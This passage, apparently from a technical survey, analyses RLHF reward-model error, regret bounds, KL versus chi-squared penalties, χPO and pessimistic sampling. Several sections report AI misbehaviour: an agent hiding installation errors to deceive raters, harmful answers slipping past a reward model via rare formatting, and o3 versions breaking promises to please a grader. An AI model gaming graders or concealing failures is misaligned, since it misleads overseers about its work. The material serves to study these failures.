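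A change in prompts also increases the multiplier. If a topic makes up 1% of the labelled prompts but 10% of the prompts in use, the change contributes a factor of about 1.35. Tang and colleagues note that developers typically cannot observe the root-mean-square error in this bound because preference labels record choices, not true rewards.

### Error-regret mismatch

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a learned reward has low error on its data distribution but leads to a policy with large regret. Lukas Fluri, the first author, gives the formal statements in a summary on the forum LessWrong. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, and error is the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards, divided by the range of the true reward. A data distribution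 D is safe for an error level ε and a regret level L if every learned reward with error at most ε on D leads only to policies with regret below L. The definition assumes that the policy is exactly optimal for the learned reward, with or without a penalty. A single learned reward that violates the condition makes D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it.

One theorem is encouraging. If D gives every action in every situation some positive probability, then for any L above zero there is an error level small enough to make D safe. For a single prompt, a sufficient condition is

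ε < L × (probability of the rarest response) / √2,

and Fluri and colleagues show that this is tight up to the factor of √2. With L = 0.1 and a rarest response of probability 0.0001, the error must be below about 0.000007. For 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000, the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or so, which puts the required error below about 10⁻⁴⁷¹. No test set could confirm such a figure.

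The other main theorem fixes ε in advance. If some policy has regret of at least L, and D gives the responses that policy uses a total probability below ε, then D is unsafe. The proof constructs a learned reward that gives those responses a very high score and matches the true reward on all others. Fluri's example is a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers in ordinary language. Harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space are so rare in the data that the model could reward them with almost no effect on its average error.

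Collecting different data does not always help. Suppose there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them share any behaviour. The probabilities that D gives to their behaviours add up to at most 1, so the behaviours of at least one policy get a total probability of at most ε. Fluri and colleagues conclude that every data distribution is then unsafe. At ε = 0.001, a thousand distinct styles of harmful answer are enough. For training without a penalty, they also show that D is safe exactly when it satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Computing these inequalities requires the true reward, so the test is useful only in small examples.

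Fluri and colleagues prove similar results for training with a penalty. If the penalty is smallest at the reference policy, and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised true reward, then a small enough error guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference. It does not guarantee low regret, because the penalty can leave a large comparator gap even when the learned reward is perfect. If D gives very little probability to the behaviour of a worst possible policy, however, D is unsafe at any fixed penalty strength. They also show that for RLHF with a KL penalty and comparisons sampled from the reference policy, the data are unsafe whenever each prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

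The formula for the regularized optimum shows why a KL penalty does not prevent this. If a bad response has probability p under the reference policy, its learned reward must exceed the others' by β ln[99(1 − p)/p] for the optimum to give it 99% of the time. At β = 1, this gap is 13.8 when p = 10⁻⁴ and 23.0 when p = 10⁻⁸. Making the response 10,000 times rarer therefore less than doubles the error required, while reducing the weight of that error in the average by a factor of 10,000.

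This argument works only if learned rewards can be arbitrarily large. If the learned reward lies between 0 and 1, the regularized optimum can raise a probability by a factor of at most exp(1/β), as before. If the reference policy gives bad responses once in 10,000 times, the optimum at β = 0.25 gives them at most 0.55% of the time. The limit becomes useless when β is small, because the factor is already about 485 million at β = 0.05.

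The negative theorems are worst-case results. They show that a low test error is not enough to establish safety, but they do not estimate how often actual training produces a harmful mismatch. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than its worst case. He offers the results as a potential explanation for jailbreaks and as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

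### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty protects against errors that become larger as they become rarer. They write the learned reward as V + X, where V is now the true utility of a response and X is the error. A quantity has a heavy tail if its chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0, as t⁻² does. A normal distribution has a light tail.

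Kwa and colleagues consider a reference policy under which the learned reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean. They prove that for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average learned reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. If true utility has a light tail, however, its average approaches the reference policy's as the KL divergence goes to zero. The average learned reward can therefore grow without limit while the gain in true utility vanishes. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

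Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is t⁻². At t = 10⁶, this is one in a trillion. A policy can produce such responses with probability 10/t, or one in 100,000, by scaling up their probabilities by the same factor and scaling down the rest. Each of these responses has an error of at least a million, so together they add at least 10 to the average error. With this tail, their average error is 2t, so the increase is about 20.

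At t = 10⁶, the KL divergence is about 10⁻⁵ × [ln(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹²) − 1], or 0.00015 nats. At t = 10⁹, the increase is still about 20, but the divergence falls to 0.0000002 nats. If true utility lies between 0 and 1, the policy built at t = 10⁶ can change average true utility by at most 0.00001.

Raising the probability from 10/t to t^(−0.8) makes the average learned reward grow without limit while the divergence still tends to zero. The penalised objective then has no maximum at any β, because the constant Z in the formula for the regularised optimum is infinite. A theorem cannot use this optimum as its comparator, because the optimum does not exist.

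The result is better if the error has a light tail and is independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility also has no upper limit, the regularized optimum's average true utility grows without limit as β falls. For example, if true utility V and error X are independent and normally distributed under the reference policy, with variances of 1 and 4, the optimum raises the average of V by 1/β and the average of X by 4/β, so one fifth of the apparent gain is true utility and the rest is error.

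It is essential that the error be independent of true utility, V. In one of the paper's counterexamples, V has a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Selecting for ever higher learned reward then mostly yields ordinary responses with large errors, and true utility never gets far above 1. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true utility, so a reward model could pass a test for bias and still fail in this way.

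Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, though consistent with a light tail.

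They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, which makes it a poor way to exploit this reward model.

Random samples, however, provide little evidence about very rare events. A defect that Llama produces once in 100,000 responses has an 85% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16,000. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured the learned reward, not its error, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that the error is independent of true utility. They cite earlier experiments in which true performance fell under heavy optimisation, and suspect that dependence between error and utility caused the fall.

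Even with a heavy tail, training might not find the harmful policies. They are one family of high-scoring policies, and the training process determines which policy emerges. Clipping the learned reward to keep it bounded rules out the extreme case, but it can introduce a new error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would then ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

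### Guarantees of improvement over the reference

Other work keeps the imperfect reward and chooses a more modest comparator. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask only that the trained policy do better than the reference policy. They assume that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ over the reference policy's behaviour, and allow arbitrarily large errors on behaviour it never shows. Measure each reward's gain over the reference policy in standard deviations under that policy. Their theorem then gives

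true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [learned gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)],

where χ² is the divergence of the trained policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. With ρ = 0.9, χ² = 1 and a learned gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.63. If the learned gain is only 0.4, the bound is −0.04 and guarantees no improvement.

A policy's learned gain cannot exceed √χ², and the bound is positive only if the gain is more than a fraction √(1 − ρ²) of that maximum. The fraction is 44% at ρ = 0.9 and 87% at ρ = 0.5. Such a policy may not exist, because the two rewards could correlate only because easy prompts get high scores on both, and the policy has no control over which prompts arrive. Laidlaw and colleagues say that a true gain is hard to guarantee in general and that developers can test whether the bound is positive. The test requires an estimate of ρ, and therefore some independent measure of the true reward.

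In the heavy-tail construction, when the probability of an error above t rises from t⁻² to 10/t, the KL divergence vanishes as t grows, but the chi-squared divergence stays near 100. The chi-squared divergence therefore penalises a large increase in the probability of a rare response much more heavily than the KL divergence does. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound does not cover this exact case, because the learned reward's standard deviation is infinite.

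Laidlaw and colleagues tested this penalty in five environments. In the RLHF experiment, they used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the learned reward.

| Training method | Median score from the larger reward model |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse and gave a modest improvement. The penalty figures use the best of several strengths, and a developer without access to the true reward could not choose the strength this way.

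In problems with many steps, the choice of divergence to penalise also matters. In a simulation of insulin dosing, policies that stayed close to the reference policy in each decision still moved patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range, because small changes in dose accumulated. Penalising divergence in the resulting situations and actions gave much better outcomes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on individual decisions cannot in general support a lower bound on true gain. For single responses to independent prompts, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

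### Robust regret and flat optima

A developer can also train against a set of plausible rewards. The usual robust method picks the policy with the best worst-case value over the set. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead minimise the worst-case regret, where the regret for each reward is how far the policy's value falls short of the best policy's value under that reward.

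Suppose two responses have learned rewards of 1 and 0.8, and their absolute errors sum to at most 1. Always giving the higher-scoring response can lead to a regret of 0.8, because its true reward could be 1 while the other's is 1.8. Giving it 60% of the time minimises the largest possible regret, at 0.48. Maximising worst-case value instead means giving each response half the time, which ignores their ranking.

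Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned ranking is correct, their policy has at least as high a true value as the worst-case-value policy. Always giving the top-ranked response would then be better still, so their policy gives up some true reward to protect against errors in the learned reward. Their bound on true regret assumes that the true reward lies in the plausible set. It therefore replaces the assumption that the learned reward is accurate with an assumption about the size and shape of its errors.

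In experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the robust method's improvement on a separate reward model peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a standard training algorithm, and 0.79 for the worst-case-value method. At the robust method's peak, the learned reward had improved by 2.53. The method reduced the learned reward's overstatement but did not remove it. The separate reward model is itself a stand-in for human judgement.

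*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* links errors in the learned reward to its sharp peaks. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, a learned reward that changes abruptly must be wrong about some of them. The paper uses this to derive a lower bound on how badly the learned reward predicts comparisons. For example, if two similar responses can differ by at most 0.1 in true reward but differ by 3 in learned reward, each such pair adds at least 0.37 to the expected excess log loss. Penalising the size of the training gradient steers the policy away from sharp peaks.

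The proof assumes a policy that adds normally distributed noise to a continuous action, which does not describe a language model choosing tokens. It also does not rule out broad regions where the learned reward is smooth and wrong. For example, a reward model that consistently rewards flattery could have a very flat optimum. The method therefore offers evidence against one kind of error but does not bound true regret.

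### Raters who see only part of what happened

The results so far treat the true reward as something that better data could reveal. This is correct when raters see everything relevant and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, because unlimited comparisons then determine the total reward of every sequence of events up to a constant. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when raters see only part of those events. They assume that a rater uses what is visible to form beliefs about what happened, then compares the expected rewards under those beliefs. Under this assumption, standard RLHF learns how good events look to the rater and, with unlimited data, selects the policy that looks best.

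In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages. When the log is empty, the rater cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 2, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −2 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. Installing openly then has a true value of 0.5, and installing with errors hidden has a true value of 0. If the rater assumes that only 10% of empty logs are hidden failures, they value an empty log at −0.2. Hiding errors then has a learned value of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for installing openly, so training selects it. The resulting policy has zero regret under the learned reward, and more comparisons make that reward more precise without correcting the rater's mistake.

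Lang and colleagues prove a general version for observations that depend deterministically on events. If a policy looks best to the rater but is not truly optimal, then compared with a truly optimal policy that does not look best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better and the rater overestimates it more. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the policy less, but it earns less true reward, as when an agent fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work. Neither term implies intent by the agent.

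A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could correct for those beliefs, but not always completely. Suppose raters who see a success message think the agent was equally likely to have had error messages on or off. Adding 10 to the true reward of one case and subtracting 10 from the other would not change any of their comparisons. Lang and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity consists of exactly the changes in total reward that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation. This ambiguity is large enough to allow unsafe policies in their error-hiding example, but it disappears in the example with the overly detailed log.

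Lang and colleagues tested four simulated cases in which the rater's beliefs were known. Standard RLHF chose a worse policy in all four, and the corrected method found the best one in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. A developer still needs an approximately correct model of what raters believe about things they cannot see.

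Biased feedback can create a minimum loss that no amount of data removes. Suppose that on 5% of prompts, one of two responses is better by 1 unit of reward, and raters prefer the first 60% of the time. The first may be better, or the second may be better and the raters misled. Both cases produce the same data. A policy that gives the first response with probability q on these prompts loses 0.05(1 − q) if the first is better and 0.05q if the second is better, so it loses at least 0.025 in one of the two cases.

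For this kind of problem, Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, derives a lower bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. Gaikwad also argues that a signal marking the biased prompts would be enough to remove the loss. With two responses per prompt, both conclusions are too optimistic, because the labels have the same distribution in both worlds. Knowing which prompts are affected doesn't help unless the learner also knows the direction of the bias or has feedback without that bias.

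### What training on a grader selects for

A policy can score well because it does what its developers want, or because it does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of policy act identically and have the same regret. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

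In one experiment, two copies of a model were trained on thousands of synthetic documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how models behave, so the copies have no behavior to imitate. If each copy then shifts toward what its documents say the grader prefers, the model is responding to its beliefs about the grader.

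Højmark and colleagues applied this to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could only complete its task by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
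|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training when the choice was a harmless one about coding style, on average over 14 evaluations. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change.

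To check the method on models with known aims, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four evaluations it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to that model's weaker training. In a separate comparison, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flaws in its tests followed the grader's supposed style much more often than the original did, with the average effect rising from 33 to 86 percentage points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the effect rose only from 2 to 15 points.

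These results come from coding tasks and artificial beliefs, and the o3 versions had not received the safety training that a released model would. They are still direct evidence that training on a grader can make behaviour depend on the grader itself. For such a policy, low regret under one grader does not predict how it will behave under another grader or when it believes nobody is grading.

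## The best policy the data cover

Many of the failures caused by a learned reward happen when the policy moves to responses that are rare in the data, where the reward can be badly wrong without raising its average error. A theorem can account for this by comparing the learner only with policies whose responses the data contain. The comparator can be any such policy, and the theorem can measure the shortfall in true reward, without a penalty.

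### From reward error to value error

The coverage coefficient of a policy π measures how well samples from the reference policy represent it:

C(π) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y).

C is the average probability ratio, 1 + χ², from the bound by Tang and colleagues, with the reference policy as the training distribution. With many prompts, C also averages over prompts. It is 1 for the reference policy and larger for every other policy. A policy that always gives one response of reference probability p has C = 1/p. A policy that samples from the reference and discards unacceptable answers also has C = 1/p, where p is now the total probability that the reference gives an acceptable answer. If one in five reference answers is acceptable, this filtered policy has C = 5.

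Let e(y) be the learned reward's error on response y, and ε² its mean square on responses from the reference policy. The average size of the error under π is Σ π|e|. Writing each term as the product of π/√π_ref and √π_ref·|e|, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

Σ π|e| ≤ √(Σ π²/π_ref) × √(Σ π_ref e²) = √(C(π)·ε²).

The bound holds with equality when the error is proportional to π/π_ref, so no smaller factor than C would work without further assumptions about the error.

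A chi-squared penalty penalizes a policy for the same quantity that bounds its reward error. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it grows too slowly to track that bound. Suppose ε is 0.001 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a policy always gives a response with reference probability 0.01, the error is at most 0.01. If the response has reference probability one in a million, the error can be 1, the whole reward scale. The possible error is a hundred times larger, but the KL divergence only triples, from 4.6 to 13.8 nats.

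### How pessimism works

Suppose a learner picks the policy π̂ that maximises learned value minus (β/2)·C(π). The mismatch in the three-term identity depends on the learned reward's error about the comparator π_c and its error about π̂. The error about the comparator is at most ε√C(π_c). The error about π̂ can be as large as ε√C(π̂), but the learner has already paid a penalty of (β/2)·C(π̂), and ε√C − (β/2)·C is at most ε²/(2β) for any C. Therefore

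V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ ε√C(π_c) + (β/2)·C(π_c) + ε²/(2β).

The guarantee does not depend on how well the data cover the learner's own policy. A pessimistic learner subtracts the penalty to allow for uncertainty. A guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the comparator is said to need single-policy coverage.

Without the penalty, the term ε√C(π̂) would remain. Nobody knows in advance which policy training will select, so the bound would have to allow for the worst-covered policy in the class, a requirement called all-policy coverage. A KL penalty does not solve this problem, because C can grow exponentially with the KL divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) cites earlier analyses showing that plain DPO needs all-policy coverage.

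Matching a comparator to within 0.1 takes roughly C/0.1² comparisons, ignoring constant factors. If the comparator always gives a response with reference probability 0.01, C is 100 and this is 10,000 comparisons. If the response has probability one in a million, it is 10⁸. An all-policy guarantee therefore requires 10⁸ comparisons if the policy class includes a policy that always gives such a rare response, even when matching the comparator takes only 10,000.

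The inequality holds for every comparator at once, but the best β depends on the comparator. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the bound is 0.2 against a comparator with C = 100 and 0.06 against the reference policy. Raising β to 0.01 changes these bounds to about 0.6 and 0.02. A stronger penalty therefore tightens the guarantee against the reference policy but weakens it against distant comparators.

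### χPO step by step

Huang and colleagues get this effect with χPO, a one-line change to DPO. DPO fits the policy by replacing the reward in the Bradley–Terry model with β ln z, where z is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference.

χPO puts β(z + ln z) there instead. This link function corresponds to a penalty that adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. The chi-squared part provides the pessimism. The KL part keeps every response's probability above zero, which the conversion between policies and rewards requires. If true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the algorithm also clips the implied reward difference between two responses to the range from −2R_max to 2R_max.

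If a policy makes one response 100 times as likely as the reference policy does and leaves another's probability unchanged, the implied reward difference between the two responses is 4.6β under DPO and 103.6β under χPO. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under χPO's penalty raises no response's probability by more than a factor of 11. Under a KL penalty, the limit is a factor of about 22,000.

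Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses to one prompt. With 1,000 comparisons, their reference policy gives a safe, middling response half the time, each of two rare responses once in 2,000 times, and a fourth response the rest of the time. The middling response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the other rare response and the fourth response have rewards of 0. The learner knows all this except which rare response has the reward of 1. About 14% of the time, neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may guess wrong.

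After a wrong guess at β = 0.05, DPO gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time and loses 0.48 against a policy that always gives the middling response. χPO gives the worthless response 0.5% of the time and loses 0.003. Even at the best β for this case, DPO loses about 0.03. In a version with two prompts and n comparisons, Huang and colleagues show that for every β DPO's loss can be of order 1/ln n or more, while χPO's is at most of order 1/√n. For a million comparisons, these rates are 0.07 and 0.001, ignoring constant factors.

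The comparator in this example has C = 2 and a value of 0.5. The best policy has a value of 1 but C = 2,000, so χPO does not close the comparator gap of 0.5.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The general result assumes that people compare pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy, and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes realizability: the policy class Π must contain the optimum of the true reward under χPO's penalty. Finally, the difference between the implied rewards of any two responses must be at most V_max for every policy in the class. With probability at least 1−δ, and up to constants, χPO's policy then satisfies

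V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ A√(C/n) + βC + A²/(βn), where A = V_max·exp(2R_max)·√ln(|Π|/δ),

for all comparators π_c at once, with C the comparator's coverage coefficient. Choosing β to suit one comparator reduces this to

V_max·exp(2R_max)·√(C·ln(|Π|/δ)/n).

A developer who doesn't know the comparator's coverage can set β in proportion to A/√n. The resulting bound holds for every comparator but grows with C instead of √C, a tenfold difference when C = 100. Huang and colleagues prove that when the policies come from a class of bounded rewards, some β achieves the √C form for all comparators at once. However, that β depends on the true values of policies, and the researchers don't know how to choose it from data.

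Guarantees that require only single-policy coverage depend on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Without it, preferences can be cyclic, and the natural target is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which this policy never gives a response more than twice as often as the reference does. Yet no algorithm can come close to the target in both, however many comparisons it has, because a learner also needs data on a policy's opponents to know that none of them is strong.

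### How large the bound is

The factor exp(2R_max) is about 7 when rewards range from 0 to 1, but about 22,000 when they range from 0 to 5. It arises because the logistic function flattens at large reward differences. A difference of 5 gives the better response a 99.3% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 6 gives it 99.8%, so comparisons contain little information about the size of large differences. Huang and colleagues describe the factor as intrinsic to the model and present in all earlier work.

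With R_max = 5, C = 100, a million comparisons and ln(|Π|/δ) = 20, the smallest V_max that is always possible is 2R_max = 10. The bound is then about 9,900 before constants, although no policy can lose more than 5. Bringing it below 5 would take about four trillion comparisons. With R_max = 1, a bound of 0.1 would take about 44 million comparisons. Including the constant of 68 from the paper's appendix multiplies these sample sizes by about 4,600.

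The class size adds to the problem. If Π consists of every setting of a billion 16-bit weights, ln|Π| is about 11 billion, not 20. Finer measures of complexity can give smaller numbers, but the theorem does not supply one for a language model. For a real training run, the theorem's bound would usually exceed the whole reward range, so its practical value is in showing how the amount of data needed depends on coverage.

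Huang and colleagues also tested χPO on summarising Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged how often the model's summary beat one from the dataset.

| KL weight β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference is not significant at the standard setting (first row). χPO does better with a weak penalty or long training, as the theory predicts. But Huang and colleagues searched over extra link function settings that DPO does not have. Most of the χPO runs also replaced z with its fourth root, a weaker penalty that is easier to optimise, so the experiment supports the general approach more than the exact algorithm in the theorem.

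### What good coverage does and does not certify

Since the reference policy has C = 1, the theorem guarantees that, with enough data, the learned policy's average true reward is not much below the reference's. The same holds against every filtered version of the reference that keeps a reasonable share of its responses. If the reference has at least a 20% chance of giving an acceptable answer to every prompt, the filtered version that gives only acceptable answers has a C of at most 5, so the guarantee against it is strong.

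The guarantee is much weaker when good answers are rare. Suppose that on some prompt the reference policy gives a safe answer once in a million times and a harmful one otherwise. A comparator with C = 100 on that prompt can give the safe answer at most 1% of the time, because C is at least the square of the comparator's probability of a safe answer divided by one in a million. A learned policy can match this comparator and still be harmful 99% of the time. Coverage concerns how often the reference policy gives a response, so harmful responses can be well covered.

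Averaging over prompts can hide such cases. If they make up 1% of prompts and the reference has a 20% chance of giving an acceptable answer on the rest, a comparator that copies the reference on the difficult 1% and filters for acceptable answers on the rest has C of about 5. The theorem then compares the learner with a policy that fails on nearly all the difficult prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1, the comparator gap is 0.01, but all of it may fall on the prompts where safety matters most.

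Pessimism also penalizes rare responses whether they are good or bad. In the earlier example of a good response with reference probability 1%, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 gives that response 99.6% of the time. Under χPO's penalty with the same β, it does so about 9% of the time, and reaching 93% requires β = 0.01. This caution is useful if the learned reward is wrong about the response, but otherwise it makes the policy worse.

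### An imitation loss and its convexity condition

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) build pessimism into the choice of reward. For each policy and candidate reward, their theoretical algorithm adds the policy's weighted advantage over a baseline policy to the reward's misfit to the comparisons. The policy's score is the lowest such sum across all candidate rewards, and the algorithm picks the policy with the highest score, with a KL penalty included. If the data contain little information about a response, some candidate reward can be low for it and still fit the comparisons well, so a policy that relies on that response scores badly.

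Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all candidate rewards, of a candidate's average error under the comparator to its root-mean-square error on the data. This can be much smaller than a ratio of probabilities. For instance, if every candidate reward depends only on a few features of a response, data on common responses can determine the rewards of rare ones. When the data and the baseline both come from the reference policy, the square of their coefficient is at most C, by Cauchy–Schwarz. Their bound on lost true reward is proportional to this square plus one, divided by √n, with a further term for the comparator's KL divergence from the reference. It also contains a factor of (1 + exp(R_max))², which is about 22,300 at R_max = 5.

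This algorithm is hard to run on a language model because it has to search for the worst reward for each policy. Liu, Lu and colleagues therefore reverse the order and find the best policy for each reward, since that policy has an explicit formula. The result is the DPO loss plus an imitation loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to baseline responses, such as the preferred ones in the data. They illustrate why this could help with three responses, a, b and c, and a single comparison, in which a beats b. DPO's loss is lowest whenever b has zero probability, no matter how the rest is divided between a and c, so the model can give half the probability to c, which was never tested. Adding the imitation loss moves all the probability to a.

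Reversing the order is valid only if the reward class is what Liu, Lu and colleagues call convex-like, which they describe as a regularity condition. For any two rewards in the class and any weighted average of their scores, the class must contain a reward whose score is no higher than that average for every policy. This holds for linear reward models, where the average of two rewards is also in the class. Huang and colleagues object that the condition is unrealistic for neural networks, because the average of two networks' outputs is generally not the output of another network of the same size.

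Their example of two rare responses supports the objection. The two candidate rewards disagree about which rare response is good but have equal imitation losses and fit the data equally well, so minimizing the combined loss can select the wrong one. If the class also contained the average of the two rewards, that average would give both rare responses a reward of 0.5, no more than the safe middling response. Minimizing the combined loss would then select the average, which would remove the incentive to choose a rare response. The original algorithm does not need the average, because it checks each policy against both rewards.

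The counterexample refutes the guarantee for the practical method without some such condition. But it has only two candidate rewards and resolves a tie in the worst way, so it doesn't show that the method fails with large networks, whose reward classes may be close enough to convex. The experiments don't settle the matter either. In GPT-4's judgements on 150 prompts, the method of Liu, Lu and colleagues beat DPO 56% to 44% with one base model and 54% to 46% with another. With a standard error of about 4 percentage points, neither difference is clear.

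### Pessimism when choosing a response

A developer can also apply pessimism after training, when the system picks a response. The usual method, best-of-N, draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. A larger N makes a good response more likely to appear, but also makes a badly overrated one more likely to appear and be returned.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the loss in true reward by the sum of terms of order C/N and ε√N, ignoring logarithms and taking rewards between 0 and 1. With C = 100, ε = 0.001 and constants of 1, the bound is smallest at N of about 3,400, where it is about 0.09. At N = 1,000,000 it is about 1, the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. They also prove that for C of at least 16, no method can guarantee a loss below ¼√(C·ε²), or 0.0025 here, however much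 computation it uses.

Their method matches this limit up to a constant. It gives each response a weight of (r̂ − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative, where r̂ is the learned reward and λ is set so that the average weight is 1. It then draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. The accepted responses approximately follow the optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty, in which a response's probability rises linearly with its learned reward rather than exponentially.

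Suppose the reference policy gives a decent response, with true and learned rewards both equal to 0.5, except once in 10,000 times, when it gives a worthless response with a learned reward of 1. Best-of-N with N = 10,000 returns the worthless response 63% of the time. At β = 0.05, the optimum under a KL penalty returns it 69% of the time, and the linear weights reduce this to 0.11%. For a fixed β, drawing more responses does not weaken the guarantee. But the best β again depends on C and ε, which a developer may not know.

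In tests of Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics problems, the benefit of the pessimistic method depended on the reward model. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N with N = 8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.9%. With the two largest, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%. The comparison used the best β for the pessimistic method but did not tune N. Huang, Block and colleagues suspect that best-of-N did well because answers were either right or wrong. The ideal comparator then keeps only the correct answers and raises all their probabilities by the same factor. They prove that best-of-N is nearly optimal in this case if N is well chosen.

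These methods still depend on what the reference policy can produce. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which seeks a balance between optimistic and pessimistic selection, notes that selection works only if high-reward responses are likely enough to appear among the candidates. It describes a line of work that fine-tunes the model to make them more likely. This fine-tuning changes the reference policy, and therefore which policies count as well covered.

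## The best policy in the class

The theorem about χPO assumed realizability, meaning that the policy class contains the optimum of the penalised true reward. But a network of fixed size can express only some policies, and fine-tuning a small share of its weights can reach even fewer. When the class doesn't contain that optimum, the problem is misspecified, and theorists usually compare the learner with the best policy in the class.

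The "best" policy in the class can mean the one with the highest true reward, the one with the highest regularized reward, or the one that most closely fits people's comparisons. In a realizable problem, the policy that best fits unlimited comparisons also has the highest regularized reward. All three policies can differ if the problem is misspecified, so a proof that training converges to the best fit may imply little about true reward.

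### Surrogate losses in a restricted class

Statisticians first studied this problem in binary classification, where a rule gives each input one of two labels and the true loss is the share of errors. Minimising errors directly is computationally hard for most classes, so algorithms instead minimise a convex surrogate such as the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score in favour of the correct label. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model minimises the same loss, with m as the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other.

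Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when a small excess in the surrogate guarantees a small excess in errors. The surrogate must be classification-calibrated: whenever one label is more likely than the other, allowing only scores that favour the less likely label must raise the lowest achievable expected loss. A convex surrogate meets this condition exactly when it has a negative slope at zero. Then

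ψ(R(f) − R\*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ\*,

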